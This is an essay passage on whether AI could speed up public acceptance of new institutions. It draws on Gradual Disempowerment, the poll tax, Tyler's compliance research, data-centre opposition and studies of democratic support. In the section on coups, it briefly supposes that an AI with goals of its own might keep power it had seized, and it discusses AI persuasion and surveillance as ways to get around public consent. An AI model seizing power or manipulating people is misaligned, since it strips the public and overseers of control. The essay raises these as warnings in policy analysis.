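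Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, already uses a simpler version of these tools. Existential Hope's *Supercooperation* describes how citizens report a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy. If enough people back the draft, it becomes an official proposal that the party's lawmakers may submit to the national legislature. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded the party in 2025, and it won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. That is fast for a new party, although its share of the vote was still only almost 7%.

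Hall concedes that many political conflicts come from opposed values, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Someone who understands a reform perfectly may hate it even more, and could use the same AI tools to organise against it. He also expects people to need time before they trust AI on political questions, since a large majority of Americans are worried about it. People would therefore have to accept the tools to some degree before the tools could speed up acceptance of anything else.

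### Months of experience and years of argument

All four routes face the objection that people don't believe in a benefit until they have lived with it. People who distrust AI will discount even an accurate forecast. The reply is that living with a benefit may take months, whereas arguing about it took years. Sachs made a similar point about Poland. He thought no consensus on free prices or a convertible currency was possible beforehand, but he reported that one had formed after three years of reform. He concluded that governments should act without waiting for agreement, which gives up on consent at the outset. A short trial with a vote at the end would keep most of the speed and still let people refuse.

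In the earlier example of a ten-year reform, replacing the six years spent winning acceptance with a one-year trial would cut the total time with AI from 6.04 years to 1.04. The trial would take up nearly all of the remaining time, and better AI could do little to shorten it. On this view there is still a minimum time, but it is much shorter than past reforms suggest.

How short a trial can be depends on how soon the benefit shows. A one-year trial can't show whether a banking rule will work in the next financial crisis or whether a pension scheme will pay what it promised. In such cases people have to rely on their trust in the institution, and a new institution has had little time to earn that trust.

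## The view that persuasion or force could take the place of consent

Trials, compensation and better information might win acceptance for a new institution sooner, but a ruler might also find ways to do without acceptance. On this view, public consent limits rulers only because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI filled those roles, consent would limit rulers less, even if nobody's opinion changed.

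Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, and workers who pay a quarter of those taxes withhold them to protest a reform. The government loses 15% of its revenue and will probably have to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies later supply most of its revenue and taxes on wages only 6%, the same refusal costs it 1.5%, and it can afford to ignore the protest even though just as many people object.

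### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they do badly if people are sick, uneducated or hostile. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because every society has had it.

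Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state has a reason to extend political rights if it needs a motivated army, and to build schools if it needs skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this happened even under autocrats. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to educate their people in order to develop, and became democracies after about two generations.

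AI could remove the state's need for people as taxpayers, security forces and officials. If AI companies earn most of the income, they also pay most of the tax. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry about antagonising the families its forces come from. And if AI drafts and interprets the laws, fewer officials can soften a bad law when they apply it.

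The evidence that states would then neglect their citizens comes mainly from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need little tax from the public, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. This is an analogy rather than a test, and it partly weakens the argument, since even these governments have to buy somebody's support. Retired people also complicate the argument. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because they vote. Perhaps pensioners are safe only because their working children would object to cutting them off, but they show that people can keep political influence after employers stop needing them.

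Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI's influence over culture to make resistance harder. AI systems could test huge numbers of messages and keep those that best exploit people's biases. Societies slowly learn to recognise new kinds of manipulation, as they did with spam email, but they would have less time to do so if the methods kept changing. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI might find it harder to organise against whoever controls it.

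Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could make the political problem worse. People would rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens.

### When the rich stop needing workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about economic elites. He draws on research arguing that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes. Unrest put the elites in physical danger and stopped their factories. Even a feudal lord needed his peasants, because he couldn't grow his own food. If AI and robots can do all the work, the people who own them lose their material reason to pay for public schools, healthcare or a basic income.

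He illustrates this with a family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars, buys food and clothes, and employs cleaners and gardeners, and the state taxes each transaction. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots kept the house and grew food and cotton on the family's land, the family would hardly buy or sell anything, and the state would have very little to tax.

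Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that grows rich on AI profits and no longer needs its citizens, whereas Carvalho describes one that struggles to raise money at all. A government that can't tax the owners of robots may not be able to afford an automated police force either. In Carvalho's scenario ordinary people lose their leverage, but AI companies and wealthy families may hold the power to impose a new institution on them.

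### Officials who refuse orders

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls this an implicit guardrail, a check on power that is not written into any constitution. Employees can quit, officials can tell the press, police officers can decline to enforce an unjust law, and a conspiracy gets harder to keep secret as more people join. A fully automated institution would lack this check because no people would work in it.

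Fisher credits Stanislav Petrov with refusing to launch Soviet nuclear weapons in 1983, but nobody had ordered Petrov to launch. He judged that a missile warning was a false alarm, so he is a better example of human judgement than of disobedience. Fisher also claims, without giving evidence, that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, though armies have done so many times. The possibility that soldiers will refuse can still be a safeguard even if most obey, because a ruler who can't be sure which units will refuse takes a serious risk by giving the order.

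Amodei makes the claim more cautiously in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He warns that a fully automated drone army could "obey unlawful orders" and let a government entrench its power, and says only that trained humans are "more likely to object". He also worries about companies, citing the East India Company as a firm that took on some of the powers of a state.

The loss of this safeguard matters most in a coup. Someone planning a coup today has to win over or frighten enough officers, any of whom might report the plan. With automated forces, a handful of people controlling them might be enough. These people would have to trust the systems, because so few of them would struggle to check what thousands of machines were doing. An AI with goals of its own might then keep the power it had seized for them.

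Whether machines obey unlawful orders depends partly on how they are designed. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should be subject to court orders and legislation, that a legal panel might control an off switch, and that developers could train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. If governments adopted these rules and followed them, an automated army might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a human one.

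### Three ways to get past a refusal

A ruler who faces public refusal could change what people believe, punish those who refuse, or make their refusal irrelevant. Each requires something different from AI.

Persuasion could take the place of consent only if AI could change the minds of millions of people on something they care about, and keep them changed for as long as the institution needs their support. If this worked, the institution would be legitimate in the descriptive sense, although people whom the AI had deceived would not have consented. The possibility of such persuasion is an objection to the second premise of the argument for a minimum time, that acceptance comes only through lived time, but not to the first.

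Punishing people who refuse requires AI that can find and penalise them. Fisher notes that governments have been able to record communications for decades but never had enough staff to analyse them all, and AI could do the analysis. A government or company could also punish people without police. Carvalho suggests that once every business depends on AI, whoever controls the leading models could cut off a disfavoured firm or quietly give it worse AI agents, and the firm might struggle to prove it.

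Frightened people comply, which is enough for some institutions but not for others. Fear can make people pay a tax or stay at home during a curfew, because an inspector can easily see whether they have. Fear works less well on nurses or engineers, who can do the minimum without openly refusing.

Making refusal irrelevant takes the most capable AI, because machines have to do the work of everyone who might refuse. To bring in a new tax this way, a government would need systems to assess it, collect it and guard the offices, but it wouldn't need to persuade or frighten anyone. Even very good machines could replace only what people contribute to an institution, such as labour or money. A vaccination programme fails if patients stay away, however well robots run the clinics, and a school can't teach children whose parents keep them at home. For institutions like these, the government would have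 to rely on persuasion or punishment.

### Which of them would save time

AI cut the ten-year reform to 6.04 years, made up of six years to gain public acceptance and two weeks for design and administration. If AI could persuade people to accept the reform in six months, the total would fall to 0.54 years. Punishment could be about as fast if the government already had the means to watch people and a police force willing to act on what it found.

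Automating the state would probably take much longer. Suppose a government needs eight years to build the machines and replace the staff who might refuse to carry out the reform. Introducing the reform takes another two weeks, so the total is 8.04 years, two years longer than winning acceptance. The government saves time only if it makes a second reform, which would again take two weeks. The two reforms would take 8.08 years in total, against 12.08 years if the public had to accept each in turn.

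These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, making refusal irrelevant can't do much to speed up AI's transformation of the economy and the government, because a state can do without its people only after much of that transformation has happened. It could make everything afterwards happen very fast. Persuasion and punishment are the methods that could shorten the transition, because a ruler could use them while still depending on human workers.

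Writers who argue for this view disagree about speed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process that needs no sudden jump in what AI can do. Carvalho thinks that AI might not cause a take-off in growth in his scenario, and that GDP could shrink dramatically, partly because households that produce everything for themselves drop out of the market. He also expects people to stop learning skills in which AI beats them, so machines might overtake people partly because people become less skilled. Rulers who no longer needed consent could therefore be governing a stagnant economy.

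Fisher writes that if AI made society move ten times faster, a single presidential term would be like keeping a president in power for 40 years. Even honest elections would then come too rarely for voters to stop a change before it was complete. Because the speed would come from AI itself, rulers could avoid the public's verdict without persuading or punishing anyone.

### What people can still withhold

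People would still hold votes, property and local veto powers during the change. An AI company needs land, electricity and usually planning permission for a data centre, and residents can object. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, people are already using local powers to resist the economic change they fear from AI. He describes public concern about AI's risks as democratic accountability "working as it should", and says the backlash has made policymakers unusually willing to act.

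Workers might even become more powerful for a while. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually takes over every task, and wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Early on, people who can do what AI can't are scarce and valuable, so a strike by them would do more damage than it would now. If real economies behave like the model, public refusal could slow change more in the middle of the transition than at the start, and then quite suddenly lose its effect.

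Votes protect people less than they seem to if politicians come to rely on AI to choose, write and interpret laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could then continue but have less and less effect. Property has a similar weakness, because people might own more than they do today and still control a shrinking share of the economy.

Anyone who wants to automate the state also needs help. A parliament has to approve the money, engineers have to build the systems, and officers have to hand over their duties. Fisher thinks AI researchers now have great power over the direction of the technology, if they choose to use it. If somebody openly announced a plan to make the public powerless, it would be easy to block.

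But nobody has to announce such a plan. A tax office might leave posts empty when clerks retire, and an army might buy drones because its rivals have them. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between states and the promise of cheaper administration would be enough to drive such changes. People could consent to each of these decisions without consenting to a state that doesn't need its people. The need for cooperation therefore protects people well against a coup that depends on many willing helpers, but much less well against a long series of ordinary staffing and purchasing decisions.

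Most of these writers offer their scenarios as warnings. Carvalho calls his a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and proposes to prevent it by strengthening competition policy and choosing some legislators at random from the population. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to oversee the government's own AI. Kulveit and colleagues, the most pessimistic, say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. A possible scenario is enough to show that rulers don't always need consent, but it can't show that an actual transition would go faster without it. The safeguards these writers propose would also preserve the public's power to hold up a change it rejects.

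## What happens when people withhold acceptance

The public can hold up a change only if its refusal does some damage. An institution that people don't accept may work badly or collapse, but it may also carry on much as before. Research on why people obey the law helps explain which of these happens, as does the history of a short-lived British tax. Communities have also tried to stop technologies they didn't want, most recently the data centres that run AI.

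### Why people obey the law

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports the best-known study, which the psychologist Tom Tyler ran in Chicago. His interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people had broken laws against speeding, illegal parking, littering, disturbing the neighbours, drunk driving and shoplifting. Tyler measured legitimacy by asking whether people felt obliged to obey the law and whether they supported the police and courts.

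People who scored higher on legitimacy broke the laws less often, even after Tyler allowed for how law-abiding they had been a year earlier. Their moral view of the offences mattered more than legitimacy, and their estimate of the chance of getting caught mattered little. Tyler also found that people judged the police and courts more by whether they acted fairly than by whether they gave people the result they wanted. Narayanan asked whether legitimacy comes from procedures or competence, and these results favour procedures. A very competent AI-assisted agency might still struggle to gain acceptance if it skipped the hearings.

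*Procedural Justice Perceptions, Legitimacy Beliefs, and Compliance with the Law* (Walters and Bolger, 2019) pooled dozens of studies. On average, people who saw legal authorities as legitimate obeyed the law more, though this link was weaker than the one between fair treatment and legitimacy.

*Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (Nagin and Telep 2017) argues that these findings don't prove that legitimacy causes obedience. Drivers whom the police keep fining may come to resent them and see them as less legitimate, so breaking the law could be the cause rather than the effect. Upbringing or neighbourhood could also affect both obedience and views of the police. Nagin and Telep point out that there is little evidence that people obey more once the police start treating them better, as we would expect if the link were causal. Even if it is causal, Tyler's six offences are minor breaches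 of old and familiar laws, so they are a weak guide to how people would treat a new institution they had never accepted.

### The poll tax

The poll tax, officially the Community Charge, replaced Britain's local property tax on homes with a flat charge on nearly every adult. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives promised it in their 1987 manifesto, won a majority of about 100 seats and passed it into law in the ordinary way. It took effect in Scotland in April 1989 and in England and Wales in April 1990, the day after a demonstration against it in London turned into a riot.

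By August 1990 about one person in five had not yet paid, and in parts of London more than one in four had not. Thatcher resigned that November, after a leadership contest in which both the tax and Europe were issues. In March 1991 the Conservatives lost Ribble Valley, one of their safest seats, and two weeks later John Major's government announced that it would abolish the tax. A new council tax, based mainly on the value of the home, replaced it in April 1993.

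The poll tax met the first of Beetham's three conditions, legality, and arguably the third, since voters had elected the party that proposed it. It failed the second because someone on a modest wage usually paid as much as a millionaire in the same town, which clashed with a widespread belief that a local tax should take some account of what people can afford.

The non-payment figures overstate how many people refused on principle. Some people couldn't afford the bills, which were much higher than ministers had forecast, and councils lost track of others who had moved. Conservative MPs who feared for their seats may also have done more to end the tax than the people who didn't pay it. Still, a government with a large majority, a valid law and the courts on its side gave up the tax within two years of the first bills.

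The council tax started two years after it was announced, met no resistance comparable to the poll tax's and is still in force, which suggests that not every new institution needs a long time to win acceptance. The poll tax seems to have failed because it conflicted with what people thought was fair, and I see no sign that introducing it more slowly would have saved it.

### Regimes that last without belief

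Przeworski, the political scientist who tracked support for Poland's reforms, doubts that regimes depend on belief. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he argues that a regime lasts as long as the people who dislike it have no organised alternative to support. Someone who has stopped believing in the government but can't see anyone to join gains nothing by disobeying alone, so she carries on as before, as do millions of others who privately agree with her.

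The end of the poll tax fits this argument quite well. People who refused to pay could join local anti-poll-tax unions, voters could turn to opposition parties, and Conservative MPs could replace their leader. For decades, disbelief in communist rule was probably at least as common in Eastern Europe as opposition to the poll tax was in Britain, but people there had no such ways to act on it.

If Przeworski is right, the speed of a reform depends less on how fast people come to accept it than on how fast its opponents can organise. A government that acted before opponents organised could set up an institution within months even if most people disliked it, and a ruler willing to use force could keep opponents from organising at all. But a regime can last without being able to do much. The Polish governments that lacked public confidence stayed in office for years but could not carry through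 the price rises they knew they needed. Przeworski's argument is therefore a better objection to the claim that unaccepted institutions collapse than to the claim that they work badly.

### A funding agency that nobody trusts

An agency might keep up its daily work after losing the public's trust if AI replaced the people who refused to help. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, July 2026) simulates such a case. In the model, scientists suspect that politicians are interfering with research grants. Each scientist can review proposals as usual, refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both refuse and flood. The agency uses AI reviews to fill the gap and can raise reviewers' pay. Members of the public accept the AI reviews, reject them openly, or go to court to stop them. Scientists and members of the public tend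 to copy whichever choice is working out better for others.

The amount of AI the agency needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

(r + 1.5p) / b

where r is the share of scientists who refuse to review, p is the share who flood the agency, and b is how much reviewing the AI can do at full use. Suppose b is 1. If 20% of scientists refuse and 20% flood, the agency needs AI at half of full use. If 40% do each, it needs all of it, and any further resistance creates a backlog that AI can't clear.

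Public acceptance doesn't appear in this formula. An agency with enough AI can process every proposal even if nobody trusts its decisions. Ray calls this a "zombie" institution. People accept AI review more readily when they think the agency is legitimate, and their acceptance makes the agency more legitimate, so small early differences can grow until trust has either recovered or disappeared. In the simulation, public acceptance determines which of these happens, and repairing the institution faster only brings the outcome sooner. Raising reviewers' pay during the crisis can do harm, because the public may see it as a bribe.

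Nobody has calibrated the model to a real agency, which Ray leaves to future work, so the model's time steps can't be converted into months or years. The results also depend on how the simulation handles chance. Under the standard method, every agency ended up with an unmanageable backlog, and chance affected only whether trust recovered. Under a cruder method, about half the agencies recovered fully and about one in six became zombies. Capacity and trust also have separate equations, so the finding that either can fail without the other partly follows from the model's design.

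The zombie agency is still a useful test of the premise that a new institution works as intended only if people accept it. The agency does part of its job by paying out grants. But peer review is also supposed to convince scientists and taxpayers that the money went to good research, and it can't convince people who reject the process, however many applications the agency handles.

### Using AI while disapproving of it

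Refusal can also block a technology. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run, despite nearly half a century of improvements in reactors. But France built dozens of reactors after the vote, so Austria's refusal did little to slow nuclear power elsewhere. In the United States it is harder to separate the effect of public opposition from that of cost, because utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

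Most Americans now think AI is moving too fast. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said it was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Earlier surveys found that 63% thought it was moving too quickly in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 71% in early May (YouGov, 2026). The surveys differ in wording and method, so they show a stable majority but no clear trend.

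Americans' views of AI's effects have worsened after two years of improvement, Semafor reports. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among people under 30, nearly half did. If young people keep these views as they age and replace older generations, Americans will become less accepting of AI.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans differs across polls. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, though differences between the polls could also explain the wider gap. About four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans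 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

Meanwhile, AI use keeps growing. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November 2025, while daily use rose from 14% to 21%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI more even though they like it less. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, but majorities say AI is advancing too quickly.

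People can use AI and still object to how it is being developed. A Los Angeles Times story quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply worried about its effects on children and wants the government to regulate it. If she stopped using it, she would lose the help and AI would develop just as fast. Her use is therefore poor evidence that she consents to what AI companies are doing.

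Some AI use is closer to acquiescence than acceptance. Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, suggests that Chinese workers may take up AI because they fear falling behind their colleagues, and warns that usage figures don't show whether people welcome a technology. Some American workers must feel similar pressure, since many employers now expect them to use AI. Polls, on the other hand, can overstate opposition, because telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast takes almost no effort. Better evidence of refusal comes from cases where people gave up an evening, or a source of tax revenue, to stop something.

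### The fight over data centres

In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the city council cancelled a plan for a small data centre less than two weeks after the project became public. More than 300 people came to a meeting in a room built for 80, and the council voted unanimously to restore the park originally planned for the site. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports the case and counts more than 300 American cities, towns and counties that have imposed bans or moratoriums.

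Most figures in the press for data center cancellations come from a few trackers, which count different things. Heatmap, a news site that also sells data on energy projects, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media to find projects that developers cancelled after local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (Smolaks, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*, 2026). The 25 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts of power (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). The projects cancelled in 2026 were worth more than $260 billion, about half of it from the third quarter (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

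McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a lower figure for that quarter from another tracker, Relae. Local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A third tracker's report, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), includes projects that opponents only delayed, so Jefferson Public Radio overstates the result when it describes the report's $130 billion as construction that towns "stopped". Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures.

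| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Cancelled after local opposition | 25 | not given |
| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Cancelled after local opposition | not given | at least $260bn |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Cancelled after local opposition | not given | about $130bn |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped after community pushback | 16 | $64bn |
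| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | about $130bn |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |

Heatmap's estimate for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so the exact sums are uncertain. Heatmap thinks its own estimate is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Both trackers show a sharp rise in cancellations. By Heatmap News' count, developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026.

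State governments also paused approvals for data centres. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for those that draw 50 megawatts (MW) or more. In August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, began a pause on new grid approvals and state permits, which he expanded in September. The Texas pause matters more because the state has 88.4 GW of planned capacity, nearly a quarter of the national total, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*.

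On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts the share of voters against data centres at 77% across all the measures, but wrongly describes every successful measure as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. Many apply only to data centres above a threshold, typically 25 MW, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. At least six places voted for outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and one measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use a lot of water, unless voters reverse it.

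The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow data centre projects. *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) reports that construction of a large data centre began there less than a month after residents heard about it. When the town voted more than a year later, the centre was due to reach full capacity in 2027. If the measure had passed, the developer might have taken the site, and its tax revenue, out of the town. A councilman said he wanted to make sure the city benefited if the project was going to happen anyway. Some of the votes were surely sincere support, since the mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned hard. Others look like reluctant acceptance of a project already partly built. In New Brunswick, the public had its say before construction began, and that may explain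 more of the difference between the two places than their opinions of AI do.

Candidates who had promised to pause or restrict data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data centres probably didn't flip many votes, so these wins are weak evidence of a national vote against AI. Democrats often ran attack advertisements about data centres, but the party won across the country that year. The local measures are better evidence because they were only about data centres.

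### What the opponents are refusing

A vote against a data centre may be about noise, water and electricity bills rather than AI more widely. Amodei sees the hostility mostly as an outlet for economic anxiety, but he also thinks AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices they cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. Such payments should end most of the opposition if bills are the real grievance, but not if he is right about the anxiety.

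Gradient Flow describes the backlash as a legitimacy problem that the industry mistakes for a communications problem. Companies made local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents heard about projects through rumour. In one case, a small township voted four to one against rezoning land for a data centre, the developer sued, and the township settled because it couldn't afford to keep fighting the case. When a company then offers more money, people may see it as an attempt to buy their consent. This is one newsletter's commentary, but it describes a real difficulty with using compensation to speed up acceptance.

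National polls also suggest that opposition is about more than local nuisance. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that more than 70% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, a larger share than would oppose a nuclear power station. Most of these people can't be living near a project. But they were asked to imagine one nearby, so their answers reflect their views on living near a data centre as much as their views on AI.

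Americans were roughly split over local data centres in 2025, but by August 2026 three-quarters opposed them, according to the Heatmap polling in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). People can evidently turn against a change within a year, however long they need to accept one.

### Whether refusal stops building or moves it

A cancelled project may be built elsewhere. The Harwood developer had first considered nearby Fargo. Gradient Flow expects a patchwork of local bans to change where companies build but have little effect on how fast they build, and suggests Texas, Tennessee and the Dakotas as likely destinations. Texas has since paused its permits. But candidates who wanted moratoriums lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and Cleanview wonders whether developers will go to those states next, or to Utah and West Virginia.

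Companies could also go abroad. Google announced a planned $15 billion investment in Malaysia in the same week as the elections. But data centres face opposition in other countries too. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) takes its headline figure from the research firm STL Partners, and reports a freeze on planning permission for the largest data centres in Scotland. South Korea's government made AI data centres a top investment priority in June, but residents of one district in Seoul protested for months to have a building permit revoked. Officials announced in July that a new site would need the consent of most people living within 200 metres.

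So far, refusal has not visibly reduced total data-centre construction. The largest American technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. That figure isn't comparable with the $260 billion of cancelled projects, because a project's planned investment may be spread over several years and some of the money will be spent at other sites instead.

The pauses can also do little to the data centres due to open soonest. Cleanview, which sells such data, counts 158.6 GW of planned capacity in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause. That is 41% of the national total, which must therefore be about 387 GW. *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* (2026), in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that American data centres' power demand will grow from about 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Planned national capacity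 is more than twelve times the 2025 demand, so developers could not have built most of it in the next few years anyway. The 56.7 GW already under construction, which the promised pauses mostly spare, is more than the 35 GW of growth in the forecast.

If these figures are roughly right, the refusals of 2026 will mainly affect what opens after 2027. By then many of the pauses may have ended. Most of the new governors want to stop new projects only until their states have written rules, and those in Texas and Ohio will have to deal with Republican legislators. The local measures that passed in November directly affect less than 2 GW of projects whose size is known.

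Refusal has done more to change the terms on which companies build. In July, a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make regulators charge large data centres for their own grid upgrades. Dagens PS reports that American banks now look more closely at local support before they lend. Limits on new building also make existing data centres scarcer, which may let their owners charge higher rents, as the National Law Review article points out. Companies that built before the public organised would then profit from the opposition to companies that came later.

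### Technologies that need permission

Amodei observes that individuals eventually adopt most technologies, and that the ones that stay blocked tend to need a collective decision. At first sight, the American evidence fits this. Americans use chatbots more each year but vote against the data centres that run them. A data centre usually needs a vote, whereas people can open a ChatGPT account without their town's permission.

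But data centres needed permission in 2023 too, when opposition led to only two cancellations. The need for permission gives people a chance to refuse, but it has little effect until enough of them take part. Between the end of 2025 and March 2026, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. Przeworski's point about organisation seems to apply here as well as to regimes, since disapproval of AI was already common before most of these groups existed.

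Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people block technologies that harm them and adopt those that help them, regardless of who has to decide. A data centre burdens a few thousand neighbours while its benefits are spread over users everywhere, and much the same is true of a nuclear power station. A chatbot benefits its user directly. Data centres can't show which explanation is right, because they both require a collective decision and burden their neighbours. Telling the two apart would take a technology that requires a collective decision but has no obvious local losers. An AI system that assesses tax returns might be an example.

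The two kinds of technology also depend on each other. Every chatbot runs in a data centre that some local government had to allow, so a town that refuses one is making a small collective decision about a product its own residents use. If enough towns refused, chatbots would become slower or more expensive for everyone, including people who had never objected to AI. In the near term, people will more likely come to depend on AI before the public has decided whether it wants more data centres, because companies can give hundreds of millions more people access from the sites they already have or are building.

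## How long acceptance takes to form

The six years that the ten-year reform needed to win acceptance in the earlier example was only an illustrative figure. Real cases range from a few months, for a road charge in Stockholm, to more than a generation, for East Germans' views of the welfare state. Public consent will hardly slow an AI-driven transformation if most of the institutions it needs are like the road charge, but the transformation could take decades if most are like the welfare state.

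### Years spent under a democracy

People might come to support democracy simply by living in one. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015) tested this in *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, using 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They compared people in the same country and year, because old and new democracies differ in wealth and much else. In a country that has been democratic for 40 years, a 50-year-old has lived under democracy for twice as long as a 20-year-old. In a country that became democratic ten years ago, both have lived under it for ten years. If the older person supports democracy more than the younger one in the first country but not in the second, experience is a better explanation than age.

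Support for democracy rose with experience of it. About 8.5 more years under democracy were associated with the same increase in support as having a secondary rather than a primary education. In Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, Fuchs-Schündeln says that people get used to autocracies in the same way. If so, a new institution would mainly have to survive to gain acceptance.

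Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, came to a different conclusion. They studied about 560,000 people in 110 countries and counted the years each had spent under democracy since the age of six. Ten more years raised support by only about 4% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. People who had finished high school were more supportive than those who hadn't by about 20% of a standard deviation, so at this pace democracy would need 50 years to make as much difference. The two studies don't compare education in quite the same way, but 8.5 years and 50 years are too far apart for either to be a reliable estimate of how long a new system needs.

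Nearly all of the effect of living under democracy on support for it came from years when democracy performed well, for instance by delivering growth, peace or low corruption. The standard for growth was low, and roughly three-quarters of years met it. Bad years under democracy had no detectable effect on support, and neither did good years under autocracy. Support therefore seems to grow little with time alone. Chile became democratic in 1990, seven years after Argentina, but support for democracy rose much more in Chile, where growth was stronger and governments controlled corruption better.

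Acemoglu and colleagues found that years of democracy before a person was born made no difference to her views, which suggests that her own experience of democracy matters and not just her country's history. The effect of that experience didn't depend on being young, which agrees with the West German interviews of the 1970s.

One survey question asked whether experts should make decisions instead of the government. People who had lived under democracy for longer were more opposed to this. An AI system that took decisions away from elected politicians would look a lot like rule by experts, so it might meet more resistance in old democracies than in new ones.

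### East Germans and the welfare state

East Germans lived under communism for 45 years, and afterwards they were more likely than West Germans to think the state should look after people. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, measured the difference using household survey questions from 1997 and 2002 about who should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. The difference remained after they allowed for income, age, occupation and other circumstances, and it was largest among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism.

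The two groups' views moved closer together between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if that pace continued. They attributed about a third of the convergence to younger generations replacing older ones and two-thirds to people changing their minds.

That pace didn't continue. When the survey repeated its questions in 2017, East Germans still favoured state provision more than West Germans did, and most of the narrowing since 2002 had come from younger people replacing older ones. At the new pace, views on who should support the sick would take another 98 years to converge. Even among adults born after reunification, those with East German parents were more likely to favour state provision in some areas, so new generations evidently inherit some of their parents' views.

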